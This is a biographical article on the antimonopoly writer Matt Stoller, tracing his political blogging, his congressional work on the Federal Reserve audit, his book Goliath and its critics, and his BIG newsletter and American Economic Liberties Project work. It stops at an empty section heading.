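# Matt Stoller: from congressional staffer to antimonopoly author and newsletter writer

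## Political blogging and work in Congress, to 2016

Matt Stoller (born 1978) is an American writer and policy researcher who argues that concentrated corporate power threatens democracy. He directs research at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), an advocacy group, and writes the newsletter *BIG*. In 2019 he published *Goliath*, a history of the American fight over monopoly. In recent years he has applied the same argument to the companies that build AI. Earlier, he blogged for the left wing of the Democratic Party and worked for members of both houses of Congress, mostly on banking.

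### Antitrust and the antimonopoly view

Antitrust law forbids companies from fixing prices together, gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, or merging when that would substantially lessen competition. The American statutes are broadly worded, so judges and officials need a test for what counts as harm. Since about 1980, the dominant test has been the consumer welfare standard, which is based mainly on how business conduct affects consumers through prices, output and quality. The antimonopoly movement consists of writers, lawyers and officials who think this test is too narrow and want the law to limit the size and power of dominant companies, for political as well as economic reasons.

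Suppose two meatpackers buy cattle from the same ranchers and compete with several other companies to sell beef across the country. They merge, close a plant and save money, and the retail price of beef doesn't change. An official who applies the consumer welfare standard will probably allow the merger because shoppers don't pay more. An antimonopoly official will also consider the ranchers, who now have one bidder for their cattle instead of two, and the influence of a single large employer over the state's politicians. Defenders of the standard reply that courts can already consider some harm to sellers such as the ranchers, and that judges have no sound way to measure political power.

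Stoller came to this dispute late. He started from a complaint about Democratic politicians.

### From the Iraq war to Open Left

Stoller earned a history degree from Harvard in 2000 and joined a software start-up in Massachusetts. While working there, he began blogging about politics in the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he sided with the Democrats who supported the war. The stated grounds for the war turned out to be false, and the people who had promoted it faced no consequences. Stoller later regretted his support, which he came to see as an endorsement of mass murder.

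By 2005 Stoller was writing with Chris Bowers at MyDD, a blog for Democratic activists. That August they published a study of the "netroots", the activists who organized online. *A New Blog to Advance the Conversation among Progressives* (2007) calls it the first report on the netroots' role in progressive politics. The Nation's *OpenLeft Aims to Open Doors in DC* credits MyDD with pushing reluctant Democrats to give more than $2 million to candidates in 2006 and with helping to block a Democratic presidential debate on Fox.

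Stoller and Bowers left in July 2007 to found Open Left with Mike Lux, a consultant who had worked in the Clinton White House. Lux wanted the site to connect activists with established Washington groups, which were to help pay for it. Stoller approached such groups by criticizing them first. After the Senate confirmed Samuel Alito to the Supreme Court, he blamed the advocacy group People for the American Way for throwing away a possible victory. The group's president, Ralph Neas, asked for a meeting, argued with Stoller over a two-hour breakfast and later agreed to buy advertising on Open Left. The site also promised to publish a full front-page reply from any liberal organization it criticized. Daniel Drezner, a conservative academic who had quarrelled with Stoller online, told The Nation that he doubted Stoller would be much of a bridge-builder.

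Little of this concerned monopoly. The closest issue was net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must carry all traffic on equal terms. Stoller helped get every Democratic Senate candidate in 2008 to promise to support it.

On 6 January 2009 Stoller told his readers that he was leaving for a job in the House of Representatives and explained why in a post called "Solving the Rootsgap". The blogger Ken (2009) quoted it at length in *Welcome to the world of the "rootsgap"*. Stoller wrote that a rootsgap opens when a leadership is "dramatically out of step with its base or the public ..." His main example was the Republican Party of the 1970s, whose voters felt betrayed by Gerald Ford and other politicians over the Panama Canal treaty, abortion and civil rights. Conservatives organized for decades until their politicians and activists were hard to tell apart. In Stoller's account, Democrats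 still had the gap. Their politicians trusted the press and the elite universities, rarely thought of the public as a source of support in a hard fight, and could ignore their own voters with almost no consequences. He did not want to copy the conservative model exactly, because he thought politicians should represent everyone and not only a movement.

The term soon acquired a narrower meaning. The Nation's *Outside In* used it for the shortage of committed progressives among congressional staff, and argued that more progressives had to work on Capitol Hill, as Stoller was doing. That shortage is better read as one cause of the gap Stoller described than as the gap itself. Ken raised the more awkward objection that a party's base and the public are different groups, and a leader may be close to one and far from the other. Stoller's definition covers both groups but does not specify which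 should take priority when they disagree.

### The Grayson office and the Federal Reserve

Stoller went to work for Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. Grayson first took office in January 2009, the month of Stoller's farewell post, so the 2008 date that some biographies give for the job is too early. Stoller was a senior policy advisor, and within days he had posted a video under his own name of Grayson questioning the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, which The Nation noted with surprise.

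The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States. It can create dollars and lend them, and in normal times it makes short loans to ordinary banks. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, sets out how the lending grew:

- In December 2007 the Fed began to auction one-month and three-month loans to banks. It also supplied dollars to foreign central banks in exchange for their currencies.
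- In March 2008 it invoked emergency powers under the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to help JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. It then opened its lending to primary dealers, the securities firms that trade government bonds with it.
- From September 2008 it lent to the insurer AIG, supported money market funds and financed purchases of commercial paper, the short-term debt with which companies cover their running costs.

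The Fed did not need a vote in Congress to make these loans. Typically, a borrower pledged securities as collateral, received cash, and paid it back with interest. In a few rescues, the Fed instead lent to a special company, which used the money to buy assets from one troubled firm.

The Fed published totals but withheld the names of borrowers and the terms they received. Its officials feared that a bank known to have borrowed would look weak and suffer a run. The law also barred the GAO from auditing monetary policy, loans to banks and dealings with foreign central banks. At a hearing in 2009, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, who had received the money, and Bernanke refused to say. Bloomberg News sued for the information and won twice in federal court, but the Fed still withheld it.

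Grayson joined Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who had campaigned against the Fed for decades, in seeking an audit of the Fed. According to The Nation's *House Rebels Force Fed Audit, Real Economy Onto Agenda*, their November 2009 amendment would have removed the blanket restrictions on GAO and let it audit every item on the Fed's balance sheet. Unpublished minutes and transcripts would have stayed exempt, and details of market actions would have been released only after 180 days. The Los Angeles Times' *House panel backs audits of Federal Reserve* reported that auditors could still have examined interest-rate decisions, and that many economists expected this to make the Fed more timid about unpopular steps against inflation. A rival amendment from Representative Mel Watt contained exemptions that, according to critics cited in Truthout's *Ron Paul, Alan Grayson Beat Fed in House Committee Vote*,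 would have kept auditors from examining the most important loans.

The committee passed the Paul-Grayson text by 43 votes to 26, against the wishes of its Democratic chairman, Barney Frank. According to the explanation given at the time, as recounted in Brookings' *The Movement to Audit the Federal Reserve*, Democrats had become convinced that their own side wanted the audit, partly because of a letter from labor leaders and progressive economists circulated on the morning of the vote. The paper also states that more than half of the committee's Democrats voted in favor. But The Nation's breakdown, with 15 Democrats and 28 Republicans in favor and 26 Democrats against, matches the recorded vote, so the true share was a little over a third.

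The Senate approved a narrower audit of the Fed than the one in the House bill. The Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) covers the debate of 11 May 2010, when senators voted on two versions. Sanders had rewritten his amendment after colleagues objected that it would draw Congress into monetary policy. The new text required a single GAO audit of the Fed's emergency actions since the start of the crisis, including a check for conflicts of interest, and required the Fed to publish the names of borrowers by 1 December 2010. It passed 96 to 0. David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, had opened the debate by offering the Paul language from the House bill word for word. His amendment lost 37 to 62, with Sanders voting for it.

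Vitter argued that a report six months after a rate decision could not influence it. He also quoted Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chairman in 2004 had worried about losing control of "a process that only we fully understand." Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, answered that officials who expected an investigation would decide differently from the start. Delaying publication does not address that objection. The Sanders text avoided it by excluding monetary policy, and became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010.

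*Matt Stoller*, the American Economic Liberties Project's official biography, states that as a staffer he "wrote a provision of law" mandating an outside audit of the Fed's emergency lending. The provision that fits this description is the one Sanders carried in the Senate. Stoller worked in the House for Grayson, whose own, broader text failed in the Senate. In a statement kept by Vote Smart, Grayson took credit for the House amendment and described the Senate's audit mandate as a separate act. The claim may still be true in some form, because congressional records name sponsors and not the staff who draft, and offices in the two chambers do share language. The record shows that Stoller worked for one of the two House members who led the campaign for an audit, but not that he wrote the text that became law.

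GAO published the audit in July 2011. Loans outstanding under the emergency programs had peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008. The largest programs, with two of the best-known rescues, were these:

| Program | What the Fed did | Peak outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines | Supplied dollars to foreign central banks | $586 billion |
| Term Auction Facility | Auctioned short loans to banks | $493 billion |
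| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Financed purchases of companies' short-term debt | $348 billion |
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Lent Treasury securities to primary dealers | $236 billion |
| Money market fund facility | Financed purchases of commercial paper from the funds | $152 billion |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Made overnight loans to primary dealers | $130 billion |
| AIG credit line | Lent to the insurer | $72 billion |
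| Maiden Lane | Financed the purchase of Bear Stearns mortgage assets | $29 billion |

The peaks fell on different dates, so they cannot be added up. The programs that had closed by then had lost nothing, and the New York Fed expected no losses on the rest. But a loan repaid in full can still be a subsidy if no private lender would have offered the same terms.

The auditors were more critical of how the Fed had run the programs. Its regional banks had signed 103 contracts with outside firms, worth $659.4 million, and awarded most of them without competition, including eight of the ten largest. The New York Fed's rules did not specifically forbid employees to invest in some of the nonbank firms it was rescuing. Nobody had tracked how much the programs together might lose if the economy got worse. GAO made seven recommendations and has since marked six as carried out.

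As POGO's *Three Takeaway Lessons from GAO Audit of Federal Reserve* pointed out, the audit was a one-time exercise, and Paul was soon holding hearings on a bill for a full audit.

### The foreclosure article

Grayson lost his seat in the November 2010 election. Stoller became a fellow of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and set out to explain why the government had rescued banks but let millions of people lose their homes. In *The Housing Crash and the End of American Citizenship*, an article in the *Fordham Urban Law Journal*, Stoller (2012) expected six to twelve million foreclosures between 2006 and 2014. The failure to prevent them puzzled him, because a foreclosure usually costs money not only for the owner but also for the lender, the town and the neighbors.

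Stoller answered with the history of mortgages. Before the 1930s, a typical mortgage ran for five years and ended in one large payment, which ruined borrowers when banks stopped renewing loans. The Roosevelt administration bought up bad mortgages, refinanced a tenth of all owner-occupied nonfarm homes, and made long loans with equal monthly payments the norm. Stoller calls the result a social contract in which a thirty-year mortgage matched a secure thirty-year job and owners had a stake in public order. He notes that racial segregation was also written into the system's lending rules.

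The contract changed around 1980. High interest rates and a deep recession broke the unions. Real wages, which had not grown since 1973, stayed flat, and households kept up their spending by borrowing, increasingly against their homes. This was a worse bargain, but owners and banks still gained together while house prices rose, until the crash. Stoller found that corporate profits and home equity had risen and fallen roughly in step since 1950, but that by 2010 only profits had recovered. Presidents Bush and Obama kept rescuing banks because they believed homeowners would benefit as before. Stoller holds Obama personally responsible for the refusal to make the 2008 bank rescue conditional on letting bankruptcy judges reduce mortgage debts, when the banks were too weak to resist.

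Stoller expected instability and "rising authoritarian structures" to follow. AELP now credits the article with predicting the rise of autocratic political forces, a claim that fits its mood better than its details. The signs Stoller listed were surveillance, harsher debt collection, limits on voting rights and the return of debtors' prisons. He saw these as the framework of a state run by creditors, but he did not foresee a popular strongman. In one section he explained why housing could not "recover," by which he meant a return to broadly shared gains. American house prices reached their low in 2012, the year the article appeared, and then rose for a decade, but prices alone are weak evidence for or against his claim.

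The article also shows that his thinking was still far from antitrust. He complains that both parties favor giant banks and writes warmly of the small local lenders of the 1950s, but he proposes writing down debts and putting private finance under public control.

Stoller worked in these years as a producer for Dylan Ratigan's program on MSNBC. Then, in 2012, he was a writer and on-screen sidekick for the first season of *Brand X with Russell Brand*, a short-lived comedy show on FX.

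### The Senate Budget Committee

In 2015 Stoller returned to Congress. In *Who am I?*, he gives his title as senior policy advisor and budget analyst to the Senate Budget Committee. Republicans had just won the Senate, so Sanders, whose amendment had produced the Fed audit, led the committee's Democratic side as ranking member. Roll Call's *From the left and the right, these two thinkers are upending Washington's neoliberal consensus* (2024) also describes Stoller as a committee staffer under Sanders. The post carried limited formal power because the committee drafts an overall plan for spending and revenue and leaves banking law to other committees, and the minority cannot set its agenda.

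AELP adds that Stoller "helped cut part of a $20 billion subsidy to large financial institutions." It gives no date and does not name the subsidy, and Stoller's own note does not mention it. The subsidy was most likely the dividend that the Fed pays to its member banks. These banks must hold stock in a regional Reserve Bank, which for a century paid a fixed 6 percent a year. By 2015 that was far more than a government bond of similar safety paid. In December 2015 Congress helped pay for a highway bill by lowering the dividend for banks with more than $10 billion in assets to the ten-year Treasury yield or 6 percent, whichever is lower. The Senate had earlier voted for a deeper cut that also applied to smaller banks, which would explain why AELP wrote "part." The date and the kind of payment both fit, but the match is an inference, and AELP is the only source for Stoller's role.

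Stoller left the committee in 2016 for Open Markets, a small group at the think tank New America that worked on monopoly full time.

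## Open Markets and the book Goliath, 2016 to 2019

Barry Lynn, who ran Open Markets, was a business journalist who edited a magazine for managers of global companies before he joined New America in 2001. In *Cornered* (2009), he argued that hidden monopolies had spread through nearly every American industry. At an Open Markets event in June 2016, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for tougher antitrust enforcement and named Google, Apple and Amazon.

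Stoller's job was to research how the Democratic Party's relationship with concentrated financial power had changed over the twentieth century. He already had a lead from the financial crisis, when officials and bankers seemed lost but the economist Jane D'Arista explained to him why the banking system was failing. She told him she had learned it in the 1970s on the staff of Wright Patman, a Texas congressman. A few years later Stoller came across Patman again in Lynn's book, which described him as having written a 1936 law against chain stores. He tells this story in *How the Watergate Babies Released the Beast of Monopoly Upon America*, an extract from *Goliath* published by ProMarket.

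### The Atlantic article

In October 2016, weeks before the presidential election, The Atlantic published Stoller's first findings as *How Democrats Killed Their Populist Soul*. The article starts with the fall of Patman, who had entered Congress in 1929 and had chaired the House Banking Committee for more than a decade. At the time, chairmanships went to whoever had served longest. After the Watergate scandal, voters elected a large class of young Democrats, the "Watergate Babies", who helped older liberals force a vote of all House Democrats on each chairman. In January 1975, House Democrats voted out three chairmen, including Patman, who lost by the widest margin.

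Patman's critics said he was old and ran his committee badly, and he had backed both segregation and the Vietnam War. Stoller argued that the newcomers supplied the votes, but that the revolt's organizers were bank-friendly Democrats on Patman's own committee, angry that he had blocked bank mergers and investigated big banks. Barbara Jordan, a Black congresswoman from Texas, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader both defended Patman.

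Stoller then asked why liberals no longer cared about a man who fought banks. He answered that they had lost the ideas of Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and Supreme Court justice who held that a country could have democracy or concentrated wealth, but not both. Stoller argued that the New Deal rested mainly on distrust of private power, and that welfare programs were secondary. The Watergate Babies grew up after the New Deal had tamed the banks, and they saw the government that fought in Vietnam as the danger. When inflation and bankruptcies hit in the 1970s, they took their economics from scholars who considered big companies efficient or unavoidable.

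Stoller then describes how Carter deregulated airlines, trucking and banking, and how Reagan dropped a large antitrust case against IBM. In 1992 the Democrats left monopoly out of their platform for the first time since 1880, and during Clinton's presidency the number of prime defense contractors fell from 107 to five. Stoller grants that the Clinton years brought 22 million new jobs and higher family incomes, but he calls the gains illusory because a stock market crash and then a banking crisis followed.

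He ended with Donald Trump, whose rise he attributed to the helplessness people feel when a few distant companies control what they buy and sell. He relied on warnings from Patman and Franklin Roosevelt in the 1930s. He did not compare voters living with more and less corporate concentration, so the link to Trump is plausible but untested. Stoller made the same complaint against the outgoing president in January 2017, in *Democrats Can't Win Until They Recognize How Bad Obama's Financial Policies Were*.

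### The break with New America

On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above those of rivals in search results. (Some accounts put the fine at about €4 billion, which fits a separate fine of €4.34 billion that the Commission imposed a year later over Google's Android system.) Lynn posted a statement on New America's website that praised the decision and urged American officials to follow it.

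The New York Times, which broke the story on 30 August, reported that Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and that Schmidt had chaired New America until 2016. It also reported that Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, he was displeased with the statement. The statement disappeared from the website and returned a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets had to leave.

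Slaughter and Google both denied that the company had played any role. Slaughter said that Lynn had repeatedly broken the institution's norms of openness and collegiality. Lynn's team replied that her own emails "clearly show the influence that Google wields" over the think tank. In one of them, a 2016 email about an Open Markets conference, she had warned Lynn that he was endangering funding for others. Twenty-five current and former fellows wrote to Slaughter and the board that her handling of the affair had damaged New America's reputation.

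No published document contains a request from Google to dismiss anyone. The emails do show that Slaughter considered Google's reaction before Google asked for anything. This is less than Lynn's allies claimed, but more damaging than what Slaughter admitted. Lynn took his team of about ten people, including Stoller, to the new, independent Open Markets Institute.

### Goliath, from Wilson to Trump

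Simon and Schuster published *Goliath: The 100-Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy* on 15 October 2019. Stoller wanted to know why leaders had concentrated wealth further in response to a crisis that concentrated wealth had caused. He considered and rejected greed, bribery, partisanship and bad character as explanations. He concluded that most of the officials he had watched were "well-meaning technocrats who did not understand what they were doing." They believed they had no alternative because they had learned a history in which big business grew by itself. Stoller argues that forty years of political choices brought monopoly back, and that technology did not require it. He calls the opposing view "inevitabilism" and finds it among Marxists as well as bankers.

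The narrative opens with the election of 1912. Theodore Roosevelt proposed to keep the giant companies intact and regulate them. Woodrow Wilson, advised by Brandeis, proposed to split them up so that the government would not have to grow large to control them. Wilson won, signed the laws that created the Federal Trade Commission and tightened merger rules, and appointed Brandeis to the Supreme Court in 1916. Stoller blames the First World War for ending this program. Kyle Sammin, writing in National Review (2019), thinks this excuses Wilson too easily. Wilson governed for four years before the United States entered the war, which supports Sammin's view.

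The book's villain in the 1920s is Andrew Mellon, Treasury secretary from 1921 to 1932. Gerald Berk, a political scientist who reviewed the book for The American Prospect (2019), considers the chapters on Mellon among its most original. Mellon owned a network of 99 banks and used it to control key points in coal, steel, aluminum and electricity, while running the government department with the most power over banks. Stoller reconstructs Mellon's system from the investigations and lawsuits that followed the crash of 1929. In 1932 Patman, then a junior member of Congress, tried to impeach Mellon, who soon left the Treasury.

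In Stoller's telling, the New Deal then dismantled Mellon's economic order. Congress separated ordinary banking from securities trading, broke up the companies that held chains of electric utilities, and restrained chain stores. In the 1940s the government financed competitors to Alcoa, the aluminum monopoly that Mellon's family had built. Stoller treats this as part of the fight against fascism, which he and many New Dealers understood as a combination of monopoly and dictatorship.

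In the postwar settlement that followed, regulators ran banking almost as a public utility, and antitrust officials made AT&T, RCA and DuPont license their patents to smaller firms. In its review of *Goliath*, which it calls "passionate, ill-focused", Publishers Weekly sums up the economy Stoller describes as one of independent farmers, family shops and mid-sized manufacturers.

The second half explains how this was undone. Early Chicago economists had favored antitrust, but in the 1950s a group around Aaron Director of the university's law school began to question its foundations. Their best-known argument concerned predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost to ruin a smaller one. Suppose a company with 80 percent of a market and a rival with 20 percent both lose ten cents on every item. The large company loses four times as much as the smaller one. To earn the money back,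 it must later raise prices, and high prices attract new competitors. A rational monopolist would therefore seldom try it, and a court that punished low prices would mostly hurt shoppers. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, extended this reasoning in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that a monopoly lasts only if it is more efficient than its rivals, since its large profits would otherwise draw investors into competing with it.

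The Chicago school's case also gained from its opponents' excesses. In 1966, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had less than 8 percent of the market. By the early 1980s both the courts and the Reagan administration had adopted Bork's consumer welfare standard.

Stoller blames liberals just as much. John Kenneth Galbraith, the most widely read economist of the postwar left, taught that large corporations were inevitable and that unions, consumers and government could balance them, an idea he called countervailing power. The historian Richard Hofstadter portrayed the farmers who had fought the railroads as anxious bigots. Lester Thurow combined these ideas with those of the Chicago school for younger Democrats. Nader sided with Patman in the 1975 episode, but the book presents him as an opponent because his movement wanted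 agencies to protect consumers and fought laws that kept retail prices up to help small shops. Meanwhile, Walter Wriston of Citibank developed a market in tradable certificates of deposit, which let his bank raise money beyond the limits regulators had set.

The chapters on the decades after 1980 describe the consequences: merger waves, the growth of Walmart and later Amazon, the bank rescues of 2008, and Trump. Stoller includes Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer among those who shared Bork's view of monopoly.

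### Patman's fall as evidence

Stoller opens the book with the 1975 vote, and his account of it shows how he argues. He asks why idealistic reformers got rid of Patman, the first Democrat to investigate Watergate. He looks for who gained and concludes that the banks did. He quotes the newcomers to show that they did not oppose the financial industry. One of them, Pete Stark, had become known for putting a giant peace sign on the bank he owned. Without Patman's guidance, Stoller argues, the new Congress panicked at inflation and bankruptcies, turned to scholars who promised efficiency, and "released the beast of monopoly upon the land."

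In his 2016 Atlantic article, Stoller wrote that Patman's colleagues on the committee ran the campaign. In the book, he gives bankers a larger role, writing that they organized it "from behind the scenes" and manipulated the young members.

James K. Galbraith, an economist whose father is the book's chief liberal villain, disagreed with this account. He had worked in 1974 for Henry Reuss, who took over Patman's chair, and he joined the committee's staff a few months after the vote. In *The Past and Future of Antitrust*, published in American Affairs, he recalls Patman as a great man who could no longer do the job without constant help from an aide. Reuss kept all of Patman's staff, including D'Arista. He pushed for low interest rates, began regular hearings on monetary policy, took the Federal Reserve's policy committee to court, and helped pass a rescue of New York City that tried to make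 creditors share the cost. Galbraith dates the change to later in the decade, when bank lobbyists gave heavily to the campaigns of the class of 1974. Patman died in March 1976 and could not have stopped them.

Stoller describes Reuss differently. In the ProMarket interview *The Question Is Whether We Live in a Democracy*, he said that the new chairman promised to stand up to the banks and "then almost immediately called a truce." Galbraith has reasons, which he discloses, to defend his father and his old employer. But he cites specific actions where Stoller characterizes, and his timing fits the record better, since Congress passed the main deregulation laws from 1978 on. Still, his account supports a narrower version of Stoller's claim. The members who took the banks' money belonged to the generation that, as Stoller says, had never learned to distrust banks.

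### Economies of scale and the A&P

Reviewers from opposite ends of politics discussed the book in outlets including the Washington Post and the Marx and Philosophy Review of Books. Kirkus Reviews raised no objections and called it an "engaging call to arms." The sharpest criticism from the right came from Robert Atkinson, president of a technology policy think tank. In *Big Business Is Not the Enemy of the People*, Atkinson (2019) accused Stoller of blaming nearly every American problem on large companies and ignoring economies of scale, the fall in unit costs as output rises.

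The test case is A&P, the grocery chain that Patman set out to restrain with the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936. The act limits when a supplier can charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods. Suppose a cannery sells peaches to independent grocers at $1.00 a case and to A&P at 88 cents, and that A&P's bulk orders save the cannery five cents a case in handling and delivery. The cannery may pass on those five cents. The other seven cents of the discount come from A&P's power to take its business elsewhere, and the act forbids that part if it threatens competition, unless the cannery is matching another supplier's price.

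Stoller holds that A&P grew mainly through that kind of power. Atkinson cites studies from the period that found chain-store prices 9 to 20 percent lower than those of small competitors, and credits self-service, better stock control and higher sales per square foot. The act did not affect such savings, which arise inside the store. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither writer measures how much each contributed. But Patman's next proposal supports Atkinson's case, because it would have punished efficient chains along with bullying ones. It was a steep tax based on how many stores a chain owned, and Congress never passed it.

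Atkinson adds that the general counsel of a wholesale grocers' association drafted the 1936 law, and that a drug wholesaler helped pay for Patman's speaking tour the following year. He complains that Stoller leaves this out. The omitted history undermines the contrast between Patman as the people's champion and his bought opponents, though it doesn't show that the law was wrong.

Stoller called economies of scale "the biggest con in business history" on Twitter, then gave a more careful answer in a later post for American Compass, a conservative think tank. He accepted that such economies exist but distinguished technical scale, such as a large factory, from legal scale, meaning a large company. A big company can own small, inefficient plants. In the early 1990s, an average General Motors plant built 206,000 vehicles a year, while the average Japanese plant of Honda, a company a third of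 GM's size, built 650,000. He used the internet as his example for networks, since its common protocols let it grow enormously without a corporation owning it.

The distinction works well for cars but less well for systems that have to operate as a whole, such as railroads, which James Galbraith gives as an example. Galbraith also asks why ten small Facebooks would be better than one. Shared standards are a possible answer, but someone has to write and enforce them, so break-ups alone would not be enough.

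Stoller wrote that the wealth of the 1920s did not really reach workers. Atkinson replies that real wages rose 19 percent between 1920 and 1929, but this evidence is weaker than he suggests, because profits can rise faster than wages even when wages rise that much. His objection to Stoller's statement that postwar America became "once again a nation of tradespeople" is stronger, because by the late 1940s the average manufacturing firm was three times as large as in the early 1900s.

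### Labor, race and the book's method

From the left, the historian Gabriel Winant criticized the same view of the postwar years in The Nation's *Is Anti-Monopolism Enough?*. Winant points out that the period Stoller admires was also the age of US Steel and the big car companies. Because these companies faced little competition, they could afford the raises that strong unions won. During the Second World War, two-thirds of major production contracts went to the hundred largest corporations. Winant argues that millions of industrial workers did more to shape the New Deal than the antitrust lawyers did, and that Stoller confuses the conflict between large and small businesses with the one between employers and employees. A&P allied with the American Federation of Labor against Patman's campaign, and Patman later voted for the Taft-Hartley Act, which weakened unions.

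Jacobin's *It's Not Enough to Be Against "the Monopolies"* (2019) likewise treats antitrust as a very limited tool. Stoller's general answer to critics on the left, in the ProMarket interview, was that the left "often doesn't see power" and doesn't study business. This criticizes the critics without addressing the steel industry or Taft-Hartley. Berk offers a better defense, arguing that antitrust broke up the empires of the 1920s and so made room for unions and regulators to bargain with the companies that remained. On this view, Stoller and the elder Galbraith each described half of the New Deal.

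Reviewers on both sides raised concerns about race. Patman signed the Southern Manifesto of 1956, in which Southern members of Congress denounced the Supreme Court's decision against segregated schools. Stoller reports this in the book, along with Patman's fight against the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s and his efforts to win Black voters. In the ProMarket interview he said that Patman "wasn't racist" and would have lost his seat had he opposed segregation. Winant answers that only five Texas Democrats in the House signed and seventeen refused. The comparison weakens Stoller's claim about the seat but doesn't disprove it, because Patman's rural East Texas district may have been less forgiving than others. Berk asks whether praise for hardworking producers encouraged white farmers to look down on people they regarded as idle, a question that Stoller's defense of Patman's character cannot settle.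 He cites historical studies that support each answer.

Critics also questioned Stoller's fairness. Washington Free Beacon's *Matt Stoller's 'Goliath'* faults him for dismissing Bork's reading of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law, as a "fiction" without using the detailed arguments scholars had published against that reading. Econlib's *Matt Stoller's View of Motives* accuses him of assuming that anyone who disagrees with him has bad motives. That accusation is unfair to his portrait of the officials of 2008, whom he considers sincere, but more accurate about his treatment of the Chicago economists, whose Nobel Prizes he presents as a return on their backers' money.

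Sammin, who liked much of the book, worried that if other countries let their companies merge and grow efficient, divided American firms would lose business to them. Stoller told ProMarket that Europeans who want a European "champion" to match Facebook are really afraid to let elected officials govern. He later gave a more practical reply, using Boeing as his example. After Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, the United States had only one maker of large airliners, so it had no other American company to turn to when Boeing's engineering declined.

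### The New Brandeisian school

By the time *Goliath* appeared, the movement around Lynn had a name and a legal theory. Lina Khan, who had worked for Lynn before law school, published *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* as a Yale student in January 2017. In it she challenged the Chicago argument about predatory pricing. She argued that losses did not deter Amazon, as that argument predicted they would, because its investors had tolerated years of thin profits in exchange for growth. Amazon could also recover the money from sellers who depended on its website, without raising the prices used to judge harm under the consumer welfare standard. Supporters called the approach New Brandeisian, and opponents called it "hipster antitrust".

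Khan wrote her article for lawyers and judges. In *Goliath*, Stoller gave the same movement a history, with heroes, defeats and a date when things went wrong. Politico called the book the movement's "foundational historical text" in a 2023 profile.

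## The BIG newsletter and the American Economic Liberties Project, from 2019

Stoller started *BIG* in 2019 to promote *Goliath* and its ideas before the book came out. He published it on Substack, which lets writers email their readers and charge for some posts. He first introduced himself there as a fellow of the Open Markets Institute, but within a year he had moved to a new group, the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP). He kept the newsletter going long after the book's launch.

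### The newsletter and its offshoots

In a typical long issue, Stoller picks one industry, often an obscure one, and explains who controls it, how they gained control and which law could change that. The website has a section called "Weird Monopolies". His subjects have included stock car racing and competitive cheerleading. In 2020 Axios cited his reporting in an article on Bain Capital's cheerleading investment. A weekly "Monopoly Round-Up" covers shorter news items. Guests write some issues. In 2024 Lee Hepner wrote about a possible break-up of Google, and in 2026 Dan Geller, an antimonopoly lawyer, wrote about private equity firms and ambulances.

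Most investigations are free, while the round-up is mainly for paying subscribers. Reletter's *BIG by Matt Stoller*, a directory entry from April 2026, describes the newsletter as a daily but lists 787 issues, an average of a little over two a week.

AELP's biography of Stoller put *BIG*'s readership at "tens of thousands" in 2022, and by 2023 the newsletter had about 85,000 subscribers. By September 2024 Substack's description, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *BIG by Matt Stoller*, had changed to "hundreds of thousands", and a podcast host introduced Stoller with the same phrase in late 2025. The audience has clearly grown, but "hundreds of thousands" is vague and Substack counts free readers as subscribers, so the phrase is a poor guide to income.

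Two other projects grew out of the newsletter. *Big Tech on Trial* reported daily from the government's antitrust trial of Google, which began in 2023. Reletter lists 86 issues, all free. In 2024 Stoller complained in *BIG* that the judge was keeping too much of the case secret. That year he and David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, started a weekly podcast, *Organized Money*, in which they interview workers, business owners, antitrust lawyers and officials. In one episode, *The Election And Tariffs At The Supreme Court*, AELP's trade specialist, Lori Wallach, explained a pending case.

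### The American Economic Liberties Project

AELP opened in February 2020 under Sarah Miller, a former Treasury aide who had been Lynn's deputy at Open Markets. *She Wants to Break Up Big Everything*, McCabe's New York Times profile of Miller, traces her interest in monopolies to a night five years earlier when she was puzzling over the unequal recovery and typed "monopolies in America" into Google. In *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch*, Lynn said that his institute had supported AELP's development and that he expected the new group to run "tough campaigns against powerful corporations." AELP said its purpose was to turn the movement's intellectual victories into policy changes.

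Miller ran the group until March 2023 and later became chief of staff to Lina Khan, whom President Biden had appointed to lead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Nidhi Hegde, who had also worked at Open Markets, is now executive director. Stoller was research director by the summer of 2020 and still holds the post in 2026.

AELP says it accepts no money from corporations and relies on foundations and individuals. The Pinpoint Policy Institute, a critic of the group, names the Omidyar Network as one of AELP's largest funders. Pierre Omidyar, who founded that network, made his fortune from eBay. AELP therefore depends partly on wealth from the technology industry, though this is consistent with its rule because a founder's philanthropy is not a corporation.

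Stoller's work as research director is closer to advocacy than to academic research. AELP lists under his name newspaper articles, a critique of UnitedHealth's purchase of a medical claims processor, a report on how dominant firms hold back new businesses, and model legislation against companies that collude to raise prices. He also promotes bills. In The Nation's *Big Tech's Monopoly on Congress*, he called two procedural measures, one of which helped state attorneys general bring antitrust cases, "the most important antitrust reform since 1976". Congress passed both in December 2022. In May 2023 AELP held its first Anti-Monopoly Summit in Washington, which sold out, as Covert reported in *Lina Khan's Anti-Monopoly Power* (2023).

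### The baby formula shortage

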